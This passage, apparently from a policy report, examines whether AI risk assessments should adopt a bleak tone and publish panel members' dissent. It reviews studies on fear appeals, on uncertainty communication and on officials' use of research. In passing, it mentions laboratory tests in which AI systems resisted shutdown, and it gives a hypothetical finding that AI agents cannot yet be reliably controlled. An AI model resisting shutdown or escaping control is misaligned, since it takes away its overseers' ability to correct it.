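Research can also change policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with 2,150 municipalities in Brazil. In the first, with 764 municipal officials, participants were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they did. In a second, telling mayors about research on reminder letters for taxpayers made their municipalities about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The finding was good news, the letters were cheap,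 and a mayor could introduce them without anyone else's permission, whereas a minister who reads about loss of control of AI has none of these advantages.

### Fear, and something to do about it

The best evidence on frightening messages comes mainly from health campaigns. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. The studies compared people who received a message designed to frighten them with people who received a less frightening message or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

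The average effect was d = 0.29. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If scores are normally distributed, a random person who saw the frightening message would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

Many of the messages included an efficacy statement, which says that readers can carry out the recommended action or that it will work. Messages with such a statement had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 without one. Most of this comparison is between studies that could also differ in other ways. In one anti-smoking experiment in the dataset, however, the frightening message had almost no effect when the efficacy message was weak (d = −0.01) and a large effect when it was strong (0.81).

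Tannenbaum and colleagues' comparison of high and moderate levels of fear is the closest to an argument about tone. Across the 21 samples that allowed this comparison, the average difference was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. More frightening messages did no better on average than moderately frightening ones, but the interval includes both a modest benefit and a modest negative effect. If the same holds for officials, the writers of an assessment would gain nothing by making an already worrying text more worrying.

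The finding may well not hold for policymakers. Of the 248 samples, 145 were university students, and the analysis has no category for officials. In the 45 samples from the general population, the average effect was only 0.14. Most of the messages were about personal health, where readers can usually protect themselves by getting a vaccine or wearing a seat belt. An official who worries about AI has to persuade colleagues, find money and perhaps negotiate with other countries. Fear also had a smaller effect when the message recommended a repeated action (0.21) than a one-time action (0.43), and regulating AI is closer to a repeated action.

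Other reviews are more cautious. The University of Waterloo course page *5c. Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* describes a 2013 analysis of six studies, which found that threats had an effect only when people felt able to act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 studies and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and in it the frightening material made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

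This research suggests that an assessment criticized for its tone could keep its description of the danger and add better information about what reduces it. The Safety Report can't recommend policies, but it can report that a particular safeguard blocked a certain share of attacks in tests. The January 2025 edition concludes that people's choices determine AI's future, which assures readers that action matters but doesn't identify an action that works.

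At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Bengio suggested that the report also set out policy options and their likely consequences, without favouring one. The suggestion appears in Digital Watch's summary and transcript of the session, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

American state officials already seem to believe that they can do something about AI's dangers. *Regulating AI* (2026) analysed reports by state committees and found that the committees consistently presented these dangers as fixable through regulation. They hardly considered slowing or refusing the adoption of AI. This doesn't show how they would respond to a bleaker assessment.

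### Messages about AI and climate change

The largest experiments on warnings about AI tested members of the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments, run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none.

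Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first survey and 0.25 in the third. The third survey also found an increase of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but this was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. If most readers had dismissed the headlines as exaggeration, their belief should have stayed the same or fallen.

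The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which worried participants more than existential risk throughout. In the second survey, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference close to statistical significance after adjustment. The third and larger survey found no such fall. This is fairly good evidence that warnings of catastrophe do not distract the public from immediate harms. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this evidence does not settle how such warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A ministry has limited staff, so it could neglect one risk for another even if everyone in it worried about both.

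Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. These messages differ from extinction warnings in subject as well as tone, so the advice is mainly about which risks to emphasise.

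Focus groups run by the messaging firm Engagious suggest that warnings about current harms and warnings about catastrophe can work together. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the OpenAI incident of that summer, and ending with possible catastrophes. The firm reports that this order appealed to conservative and liberal men and women. Focus groups are small and the participants were not officials, so this is weak evidence.

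Research on climate change suggests that the same news can move people in opposite directions. The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change* reports that people who strongly believed in man-made climate change responded more to unexpectedly bad news about warming than to unexpectedly good news, while those with weaker beliefs did the reverse. A bleak report could therefore alarm worried readers and put off sceptical ones, yet have an average effect of zero. That would matter for AI, where governments already disagree about whether international bodies should be involved.

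The table summarises the main studies. None of those on officials varied tone while keeping the findings the same.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Officials: over 7,300 US state legislative offices | Story, expert information or background | Engagement 34% higher for stories, 28% for expert information |
| Winett and colleagues | Officials: 623 US legislators | Story, argument, both or neither | Story lowered intention to promote a policy by 0.36 points out of 7 |
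| Bosetti and colleagues | Officials: 217 at a climate summit; also MBA students | Format of climate forecasts | Officials trusted their earlier beliefs more; added detail helped |
| Hjort and colleagues | Officials: mayors and others in Brazil | Whether they learned of research | Adoption of a simple policy rose by 10 percentage points |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Mostly students and the public: 27,372 people | Level of fear in the message | d = 0.29 overall; −0.05 for high compared with moderate fear |
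| Hoes and Gilardi | Public: 10,800 people | Headlines about different risks or benefits | Belief in catastrophic risk rose by 0.25 to 0.28 points out of 5 |

### How governments have used the reports

Political leaders can draw an encouraging message from an assessment of AI's dangers. In a 2025 UK government press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the Safety Report would give decision-makers the evidence they needed to "seize the opportunities of AI". He connected it to jobs, public services and the government's plan for economic growth. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, called safety a foundation for trust and adoption.

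Both ministers used an edition about risks to support wider use of AI, evidently undeterred by its tone. But ministers word press releases carefully, and their private reactions may have been less positive.

When António Guterres presented the UN panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026, he described both AI's promise and its potential harm, then told governments, "Do not wait." The UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) records that he sent the assessment to every government before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. He added that "we can no longer say we did not know", which makes the report a reason to hold governments responsible if they fail to act.

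At the New Delhi session on the Safety Report, Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said policymakers have to turn an understanding of safety into "operable guardrails", often through standards, regulations and laws. She warned that badly targeted rules could slow innovation and give citizens a false sense of protection. Her example of quick action was a law from the previous year that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once they know about them. In Digital Watch's transcript, she does not credit the Safety Report with that law, which Singapore introduced before the 2026 edition came out.

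Researchers have also used the Safety Report to set their own agenda. The Singapore Consensus, for example, draws on it to call for better ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

In these examples, the assessments gave speakers a shared reference and some authority, but none of the speakers identified a decision they would have made differently without the report. Public citations are an imperfect measure of influence, because a minister can cite a report to defend a decision already made, and an official can rely on one for months without naming it. Drafts of laws, briefing notes and interviews with the officials who wrote them would be much better evidence.

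### Why the changing summits are poor evidence

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park with the AI Safety Summit and have since moved away from safety as their main theme. The Seoul summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, the Paris meeting in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the New Delhi meeting a year later was called the AI Impact Summit. Someone who agrees with Seoighe might conclude that governments were tired of gloomy reports.

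The timing makes it difficult to believe that the Safety Report's tone caused the AI summits to broaden their agenda. The interim edition came out on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit began, and the organisers had already broadened that summit's agenda by then. The January 2025 edition appeared less than two weeks before the Paris summit, and the UK's press release for it already used the name "AI Action Summit". The interim edition could in principle have influenced the planning for Paris, but its tone can't explain a change that had begun in Seoul.

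Each host also had its own priorities, the United States had a new administration from January 2025, and competition for AI investment was growing. There was no second series of summits with a more hopeful report to compare against. The reports' wording changed only slightly over this period, and if anything became a little less bleak, while the summits' themes changed much more.

Likewise, if a future summit agreed on strict safety rules just after an alarming assessment, that would not show that the assessment's tone had influenced the delegates. They might have been responding to a recent accident, or to the same events that had led to the alarming tone.

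### One finding in two tones

An experiment could separate the effect of tone from these other influences. The UK's press release for the January 2025 edition reports that managing the risks of general-purpose AI still involves many challenges, but that there are promising areas for research, and progress is possible. The experiment could compare these two versions of that finding.

> **Hopeful:** Managing the risks of general-purpose AI still involves many challenges, but there are promising areas for research and progress is possible.

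> **Bleak:** There are promising areas for research and progress is possible, but managing the risks of general-purpose AI still involves many challenges.

The two sentences make the same claims in almost the same words but in a different order, and readers tend to take whatever follows "but" as the main point. Reordering one sentence would probably have a tiny effect, so the experiment should change the order throughout a summary of several pages, including in its headings and sections.

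It is hard to change the tone of an assessment without changing its content. Replacing "many challenges" with "no solution in sight" would make the text bleaker, but it would also add a claim. Differences in findings can look like differences in tone. At another session in New Delhi, covered in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), France's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, compared two forecasts about work. If AI eliminates jobs, governments might consider a universal basic income, but if it transforms them, retraining makes more sense. The first forecast is gloomier, but an official who responded differently to it would be reacting to its content. Before the experiment, independent experts should therefore check that both versions make the same claims.

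Half the participants in each group should also read a sentence about a safeguard and how well it worked in tests. The four resulting versions would help separate the two ways a bleak tone might do damage. If officials conclude that nothing will help, the bleak version should do worst without the extra sentence, and adding that sentence should narrow the gap. If they suspect exaggeration, the sentence should make less difference, and they should rate the bleak version's writers as less trustworthy.

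The researchers would have to measure each step. They could ask officials whether action would reduce the risk and whether the authors had exaggerated it. They could then use each official's estimates before and after reading to calculate how much weight that official gave the report. To measure behaviour, they could offer a briefing and record who accepted. They should also check that readers noticed the difference in tone. Only 71 of the 248 samples in the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues came from studies that asked people how afraid they felt.

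Such an experiment would need many officials. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, a common rule of thumb is

participants per group ≈ 16 / d².

Detecting an effect of 0.2 between the two tones would take about 400 officials per group, or 800 in total. Detecting whether the extra sentence changed the effect of tone by the same amount would take about four times as many, or 3,200. Winett and colleagues had about 156 legislators in each of their four groups, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size.

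Few officials will complete a long survey, but researchers can email thousands of legislative offices, as Schiff and Schiff did. Researchers could send each office one of the four summaries at random, record which offices ask for a briefing, and track the legislators' bills and questions on AI for the next year. Legislators introduce few bills on any one subject, so even this experiment might detect a change in attention but miss a change in policy.

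## Does publishing dissent inform readers or weaken the assessment?

Publishing dissent probably both informs readers and weakens the assessment. Readers who learn that some experts disagree get a more accurate picture, but experiments suggest that they also become slightly less keen to act on the majority's finding. Their trust in the experts seems to fall little, if at all. Most of these experiments gave short texts to members of the public, however, and nobody appears to have tested how a minority statement in an AI assessment affects the officials who would read it.

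### The case for publishing

A reader who sees only the majority's conclusion can't tell how the panel reached it. The members may have had incompatible reasons for agreeing, or a few may have thought the others ignored decisive evidence. Dang (2023) argues in *Minority Reports* that scientific groups without a consensus should publish a minority report alongside the majority's. If both reports cite the same experiments and draw opposite conclusions, the reader learns that those experiments don't settle the question.

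The prospect of a dissent may also improve the majority's text. Dang cites the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who thinks committees would be less likely to overstate or understate uncertainty if a member could object publicly. Dang also cites Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, who found that an impressive dissent led the majority's author to refine and clarify the opinion. But a dissent can do more damage to an AI assessment than to a Supreme Court ruling, because the ruling is binding even when justices dissent, while the assessment can only persuade.

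Publishing dissent also protects members who reject a finding. Dang points out that without a minority report, they can either appear to support the finding or leave, as Richard Tol did. A blanket disclaimer doesn't let them identify the finding they reject.

The Many Smiles Collaboration, a group of 21 laboratories, planned for this problem. It recruited both supporters and critics to test the theory that people's facial expressions influence their emotions. The members agreed in advance that anyone with a substantial objection could publish it with the main results. After collecting data from just under 4,000 people, they found their remaining disagreements minor enough to describe in the main text, so nobody needed the option. The organisers still reported that it had made collaborators more confident about taking part.

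Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists. In their view, a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the deliberation behind it, which improves when it includes a minority that the others can't simply dismiss. They recommend "deliberative acceptance", based on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea that a group can jointly accept a position that some members don't personally believe. Members let a conclusion stand as the group's because they have debated it properly, and the group accurately reports how much they still disagree.

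The UN panel has done only the first part of this, because its preliminary report does not describe the members' remaining disagreements. In *Consensus*, a conference talk about the IPCC, Beatty similarly criticizes procedures that require only that nobody openly objects.

Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, argues that science has often progressed without consensus, so consensus has no special status as a sign of truth or rationality. She wants philosophers to develop an "epistemology of dissent". Her argument is about research rather than reports for governments, but an assessment can affect research by making a question look settled. Funders may then stop supporting the minority's line of work, which would be premature for a problem like loss of control, where researchers don't yet agree on how to measure the risk.

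### When a split is more convincing than unanimity

A published dissent can make the majority's finding more credible if readers would otherwise suspect that the members followed their chair. Suppose ten experts vote on a claim that a reader considers equally likely to be true or false. On an open panel, each expert judges independently and is right 80% of the time. On a conformist panel, nine members copy the chair, who is also right 80% of the time. The reader thinks the two kinds of panel are equally likely.

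If all ten experts endorse the claim, the probability that it is true is

(0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

This is barely better than one expert's opinion. But if the vote is 6 to 4, the reader knows the panel is open, because a conformist panel never splits. Each vote for the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 4 (0.8 / 0.2), and each vote against divides them by 4. With two more votes for than against, the odds are 4² to 1, or 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. A vote of 9 to 1 would make the claim almost certain.

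Real experts read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, so a split vote among them is much weaker evidence than in the example, and may be no stronger than a unanimous one. But the example does show that unanimity is weak evidence once readers suspect conformity. A published dissent suggests that members were free to object, which makes their silence about the other findings stronger evidence that they agreed.

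New panels may be especially tempted to hide their disagreements. *Masking Expert Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes an argument that experts with a good track record can keep the public's confidence despite disagreeing, but that experts without one may need to play down their disagreements. The UN panel has published only one preliminary report and one brief, so it has almost no track record.

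### The case against publishing

A minister who reads one finding and one objection may think the members are evenly split, even if 39 support the finding and one opposes it. The objection also stands out because most findings don't have one. Journalists will probably find the objection more interesting than the agreement.

Governments may also want a settled text to build on. Velasco and colleagues argue that consensus gives policymakers a stable foundation, and that without one, attempts to make AI benefit the public can be "torn down and rebuilt". A published split could give a new government an excuse to reverse its predecessor's policy. But if the experts are divided, hiding the split makes the policy look stable only until someone finds out.

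Interested parties can exploit dissent too. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how tobacco companies, and later opponents of environmental regulation, relied on a small number of scientists to make well-supported findings look contested. These groups only had to persuade governments and the public that scientists were still debating the findings, since that was a reason to wait.

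Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011) found in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions* that Americans who thought climate scientists disagreed widely were less likely to support climate policies. This is only a correlation, and people who already dislike a policy may prefer to believe that the science is unsettled.

AI companies have a lot of money at stake, and a dissenting note in an official assessment would be more useful to them than a study they had paid for. A lobbyist could truthfully tell a legislator that the UN's own experts disagree, without mentioning that only one expert disagreed, and with only one of 200 findings. Campaigners could do the same with a note from a member who thought the report understated the risk of extinction.

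Being able to publish a note might also make members less willing to compromise. A member could exaggerate a small difference to justify a note, or threaten to publish one unless the others change the text. Some evidence suggests that members seldom go as far as publishing one. From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health convened panels to report on contested medical questions, and members who disagreed could publish a minority report. Dang notes that the panels produced more than 160 reports but only three minority reports.

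This makes it unlikely that an AI panel would receive many dissents. But those figures would not include successful threats to dissent, because the majority would have changed the text to prevent a minority report. The low number may also mean that members felt pressure to agree.

### Can a panel screen out bad dissent?

One response to manufactured doubt is to publish only honest dissent. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann (2014) accept that industries and think tanks have funded dissenting research to create doubt and delay regulation, but they call it "misguided and dangerous" to treat dissent itself as the obstacle. In their later book, *The Fight Against Doubt*, they argue that the usual criteria for identifying inappropriate dissent are flawed. They propose instead making scientific institutions more trustworthy and being more realistic about how much science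 can settle in a policy dispute.

A dissent can also reach the public even if the panel suppresses it. A company whose objection is left out can still buy advertisements and brief reporters. If a panel member's objection comes out later, it may do more harm than a published note would have, because the panel will seem to have hidden it.

Miller (2021), in *When Is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, replies that policymakers can identify some bad dissent by three conditions: a politically illegitimate process produced it, it unfairly distributes the risks of being wrong, and it relies on a standard of evidence outside the accepted range. Dissent from scientists whom a tobacco company secretly paid to demand impossible levels of proof, while smokers bore the risk, would meet all three.

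The first condition is fairly easy for an AI panel to check, as long as members disclose who pays them. The third is much harder to apply to loss of control, because there is hardly an accepted range. Some researchers see a serious warning when AI systems resist shutdown in laboratory tests, while others want evidence from ordinary use. A panel that excluded either group for having the wrong standard of evidence would be taking sides in the dispute it was supposed to describe.

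Dang is less worried about fringe views, because a group whose members respond to reasons and care about the truth is unlikely to produce a fringe report. This makes choosing members more important than screening their notes.

### How readers react to uncertainty and disagreement

A panel can be uncertain without being divided. If each of forty members thinks the chance of a serious accident could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, they are uncertain but agree with one another. If twenty are sure it is 1% and the other twenty are sure it is 50%, they are divided. A report that gave only the range "1% to 50%" would read the same in both cases.

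Disagreement seems to put readers off more than other kinds of uncertainty do. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed 48 experiments and found that most of the negative effects, such as lower credibility, came from studies that presented uncertainty as disagreement or conflict among scientists. Disagreement never had a positive effect in these studies, while error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none.

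The best-known experiment on dissent, reported in Aklin and Urpelainen's *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), varied what 1,000 Americans were told about the level of scientific agreement on an environmental problem. Even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for addressing it. Support was highest among people who were told nothing about the scientific debate, apparently because they assumed that nearly all scientists agreed. Aklin and Urpelainen concluded that a stronger consensus would not increase support unless the sceptics became almost silent.

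This result may not apply to AI, because people who follow the public argument about AI risk are unlikely to think that the experts agree. If they learned that 34 of 40 panel members accept a warning, they could find more agreement than they expected and become more supportive.

Later studies have mostly found smaller effects. In an experiment with 2,247 people, Gustafson and Rice (2019) found that describing scientific findings as uncertain usually made no significant difference, although disagreement occasionally had a small negative effect. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 71 studies with 62,895 participants. Reading about disagreement made people's attitudes to the subject slightly less favourable (d = −0.12) but did not significantly affect how credible they found the information or its source,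 or what they intended to do.

The texts in these studies had a median length of 123 words, and Guo and colleagues found that people's attitudes held up slightly better when the text was longer. An assessment has room to explain a disagreement, so reporting one there might do less harm than in a short news story. But communicating uncertainty reduced credibility in countries where people tend to be uncomfortable with it, such as Japan and South Korea (d = −0.15), though not elsewhere. Most of the evidence for those countries came from a single project, but it suggests that governments may not all react as American volunteers do.

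Vague wording may damage trust more than uncertainty itself. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text containing a number, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. One group saw only the estimate. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that the number was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

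Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone and 4.31 with the range, not a significant difference, but it fell to 3.51 with the vague sentence. The vague sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, though a second experiment did not find this effect. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes a later study of COVID-19 figures with more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. In that study, a range slightly reduced trust in the figures but not in their source, while a vague statement reduced trust in both.

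"Some experts disagree" resembles the vague sentence in these experiments, and "six of forty members disagree" is closer to the range. But a count might still put readers off because, unlike a range, it describes a conflict between experts rather than something nobody knows. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, describes work on a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. Sources seemed less credible when half the experts asserted the link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that it was uncertain. But in another study the review describes, people trusted the medical profession more when outside researchers pointed out the uncertainty than when the scientists who had done the work did so.

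A panel shouldn't respond to such findings by calling a disagreement "uncertainty" just because readers prefer that term. The term would be accurate only if the members were individually unsure.

Admitting uncertainty seems to do little harm to trust overall. Dries, Schneider and colleagues combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (2026) and found no overall effect, with no significant result in 23 of them. But most of the studies used fictitious communicators, and readers may react differently to an institution they already like or distrust, or to a message they already believe. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested the idea that stated uncertainty harms trust more when the evidence fits a reader's existing beliefs. If that idea is right,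 publishing a doubt about an AI warning could reduce trust in the assessment most among the ministers who were already worried.

Being open about uncertainty can protect trust over time. In a study described in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Batteux and colleagues told some people from the start that the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines was uncertain, and gave others a more confident message. When people then learned that the vaccines worked less well than they had been told, trust in a government representative generally fell, but less among those who had heard about the uncertainty. AI assessments go out of date quickly, so their writers will often have to correct them.

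These studies measured trust, attitudes and support much more often than readers' understanding of expert opinion. Suppose a reader assumes that 99% of experts accept a finding, learns that 85% do, and becomes less willing to support a law. That reader is better informed. If the same reader instead concludes that experts are evenly split, the dissent has misled them. Nash's *On the Political Costs of Scientific Dissent* addresses the second kind of case, in which statements about science leave many non-experts with false beliefs. A fall in support could occur in either case, but an experiment could distinguish them by asking readers to estimate how many experts agree.

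There is little evidence on how officials respond to published disagreement. Bosetti and colleagues tested policymakers in Paris, who did not dismiss climate forecasts when they saw that individual models gave different results.

### Does it matter who dissents?

Publishing a dissenter's name and employer is supposed to help readers judge the objection. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on whether readers use this kind of information, with 105 students, 110 people recruited online and 105 Australians. Each participant read 16 news items of about 50 words, in which a scientist made a claim and another expert called it debatable. The second expert either worked in the relevant field or didn't, and either had a vested interest or didn't.

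Participants in all three experiments paid attention to expertise. Among the Australians, for example, trust in the first scientist averaged 7.05 out of 10 when the critic came from another field and 6.55 when the critic was a specialist. Vested interests had a small effect on the students' trust in the first scientist but no significant effect in the other two groups.

The Australians noticed vested interests to some extent, rating critics who had one an average of 3.96 out of 10 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.95 for critics without one. But this lower trust did not generally restore their belief in the claim. A panel that discloses a dissenter's job at an AI company therefore can't assume that readers will discount the objection. Every item in the study included a critic, so van Antwerpen and colleagues could compare different critics but couldn't measure the effect of having a critic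 at all.

### Four ways to print the same objection

Suppose a hypothetical panel of forty finds that developers cannot yet reliably keep AI agents under control. Six members think this finding is too strong because the known failures happened in tests without ordinary security measures. The table shows four ways to publish their objection.

| Design | What the panel prints |
|---|---|
| Unexplained named note | The six names, followed by "do not support this finding" |
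| Reasoned statement with a reply | A signed paragraph about the missing security measures, and a signed answer from the majority |
| Count | "34 members accept this finding and six reject it" |
| Anonymous reporting | "A minority thought this too strong, because the known failures happened in tests without ordinary security measures" |

At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a minister can read about 2,400 words in ten minutes. A note that names the dissenters without explaining their objection takes only a few seconds to read, but the minister has to guess what the objection is. The minister will probably judge it by whether any of the names are familiar, so one famous computer scientist could be more persuasive than five less famous security specialists.

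For a government-nominated member, such as an adviser to the Safety Report, the unexplained note is the riskiest of the four designs. Journalists will ask the member's ministry what the objection means, and the ministry may have to defend a position it never took. The member also gains little, because the note doesn't include the reasons for the objection.

The minister learns the most from the reasoned statement and reply. They show that the dispute is about how the tests were set up, so the minister can ask an adviser whether newer tests have better security. But reading a 300-word statement and a 180-word reply would take two minutes, a fifth of the time available, for a single finding. The panel could put one sentence from each side in the summary and the full exchange in an annex.

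This design requires more work from the nominated member, who also has to accept a public rebuttal, but a technical explanation makes the objection look less like government policy. Officials whose governments discourage them from speaking publicly would probably still stay silent.

A count shows the minister how much support the objection has, so one dissenter doesn't look like half the panel. The count can still mislead. Suppose eight of the forty members are security specialists and five of them are among the six objectors. The panel accepts the finding by 34 to 6, but its specialists reject it by 5 to 3. The minister would want to know both results. Forty appointed experts also aren't a random sample of the field.

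Publishing a vote count poses very little risk to a nominated member if the ballot is secret, because the ministry can ask how its nominee voted but can't check the answer. Secrecy protects members less when the vote is nearly unanimous, since people will try to work out who the lone objector was.

With anonymous reporting, the minister learns in one sentence why someone objected, but not how many people did. Anonymity protects officials better than a signed statement, though not completely, and it can hide a conflict of interest. Van Antwerpen and colleagues' results suggest that many readers would ignore the conflict even if it were disclosed, but the minister's staff might not.

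The panel could avoid most of these problems by reporting how many members disagreed and why, without naming them: "Six of the forty members, including five of the eight security specialists, thought this too strong because the known failures happened in tests without ordinary security measures." The panel could add how many of the six work for AI companies, as long as that didn't identify them. Members who wanted to sign a longer statement could still do so in an annex, with a reply from the majority.

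A panel could discourage members from holding out for a note by following Dang's advice to use minority reports only for disagreements that it cannot resolve in the main text. It could also require a second member to support each note. This requirement would filter out some eccentric objections, but it would have kept Anthony Lo Sasso's dissent out of the report on women's health care, since none of the other 15 committee members supported it.
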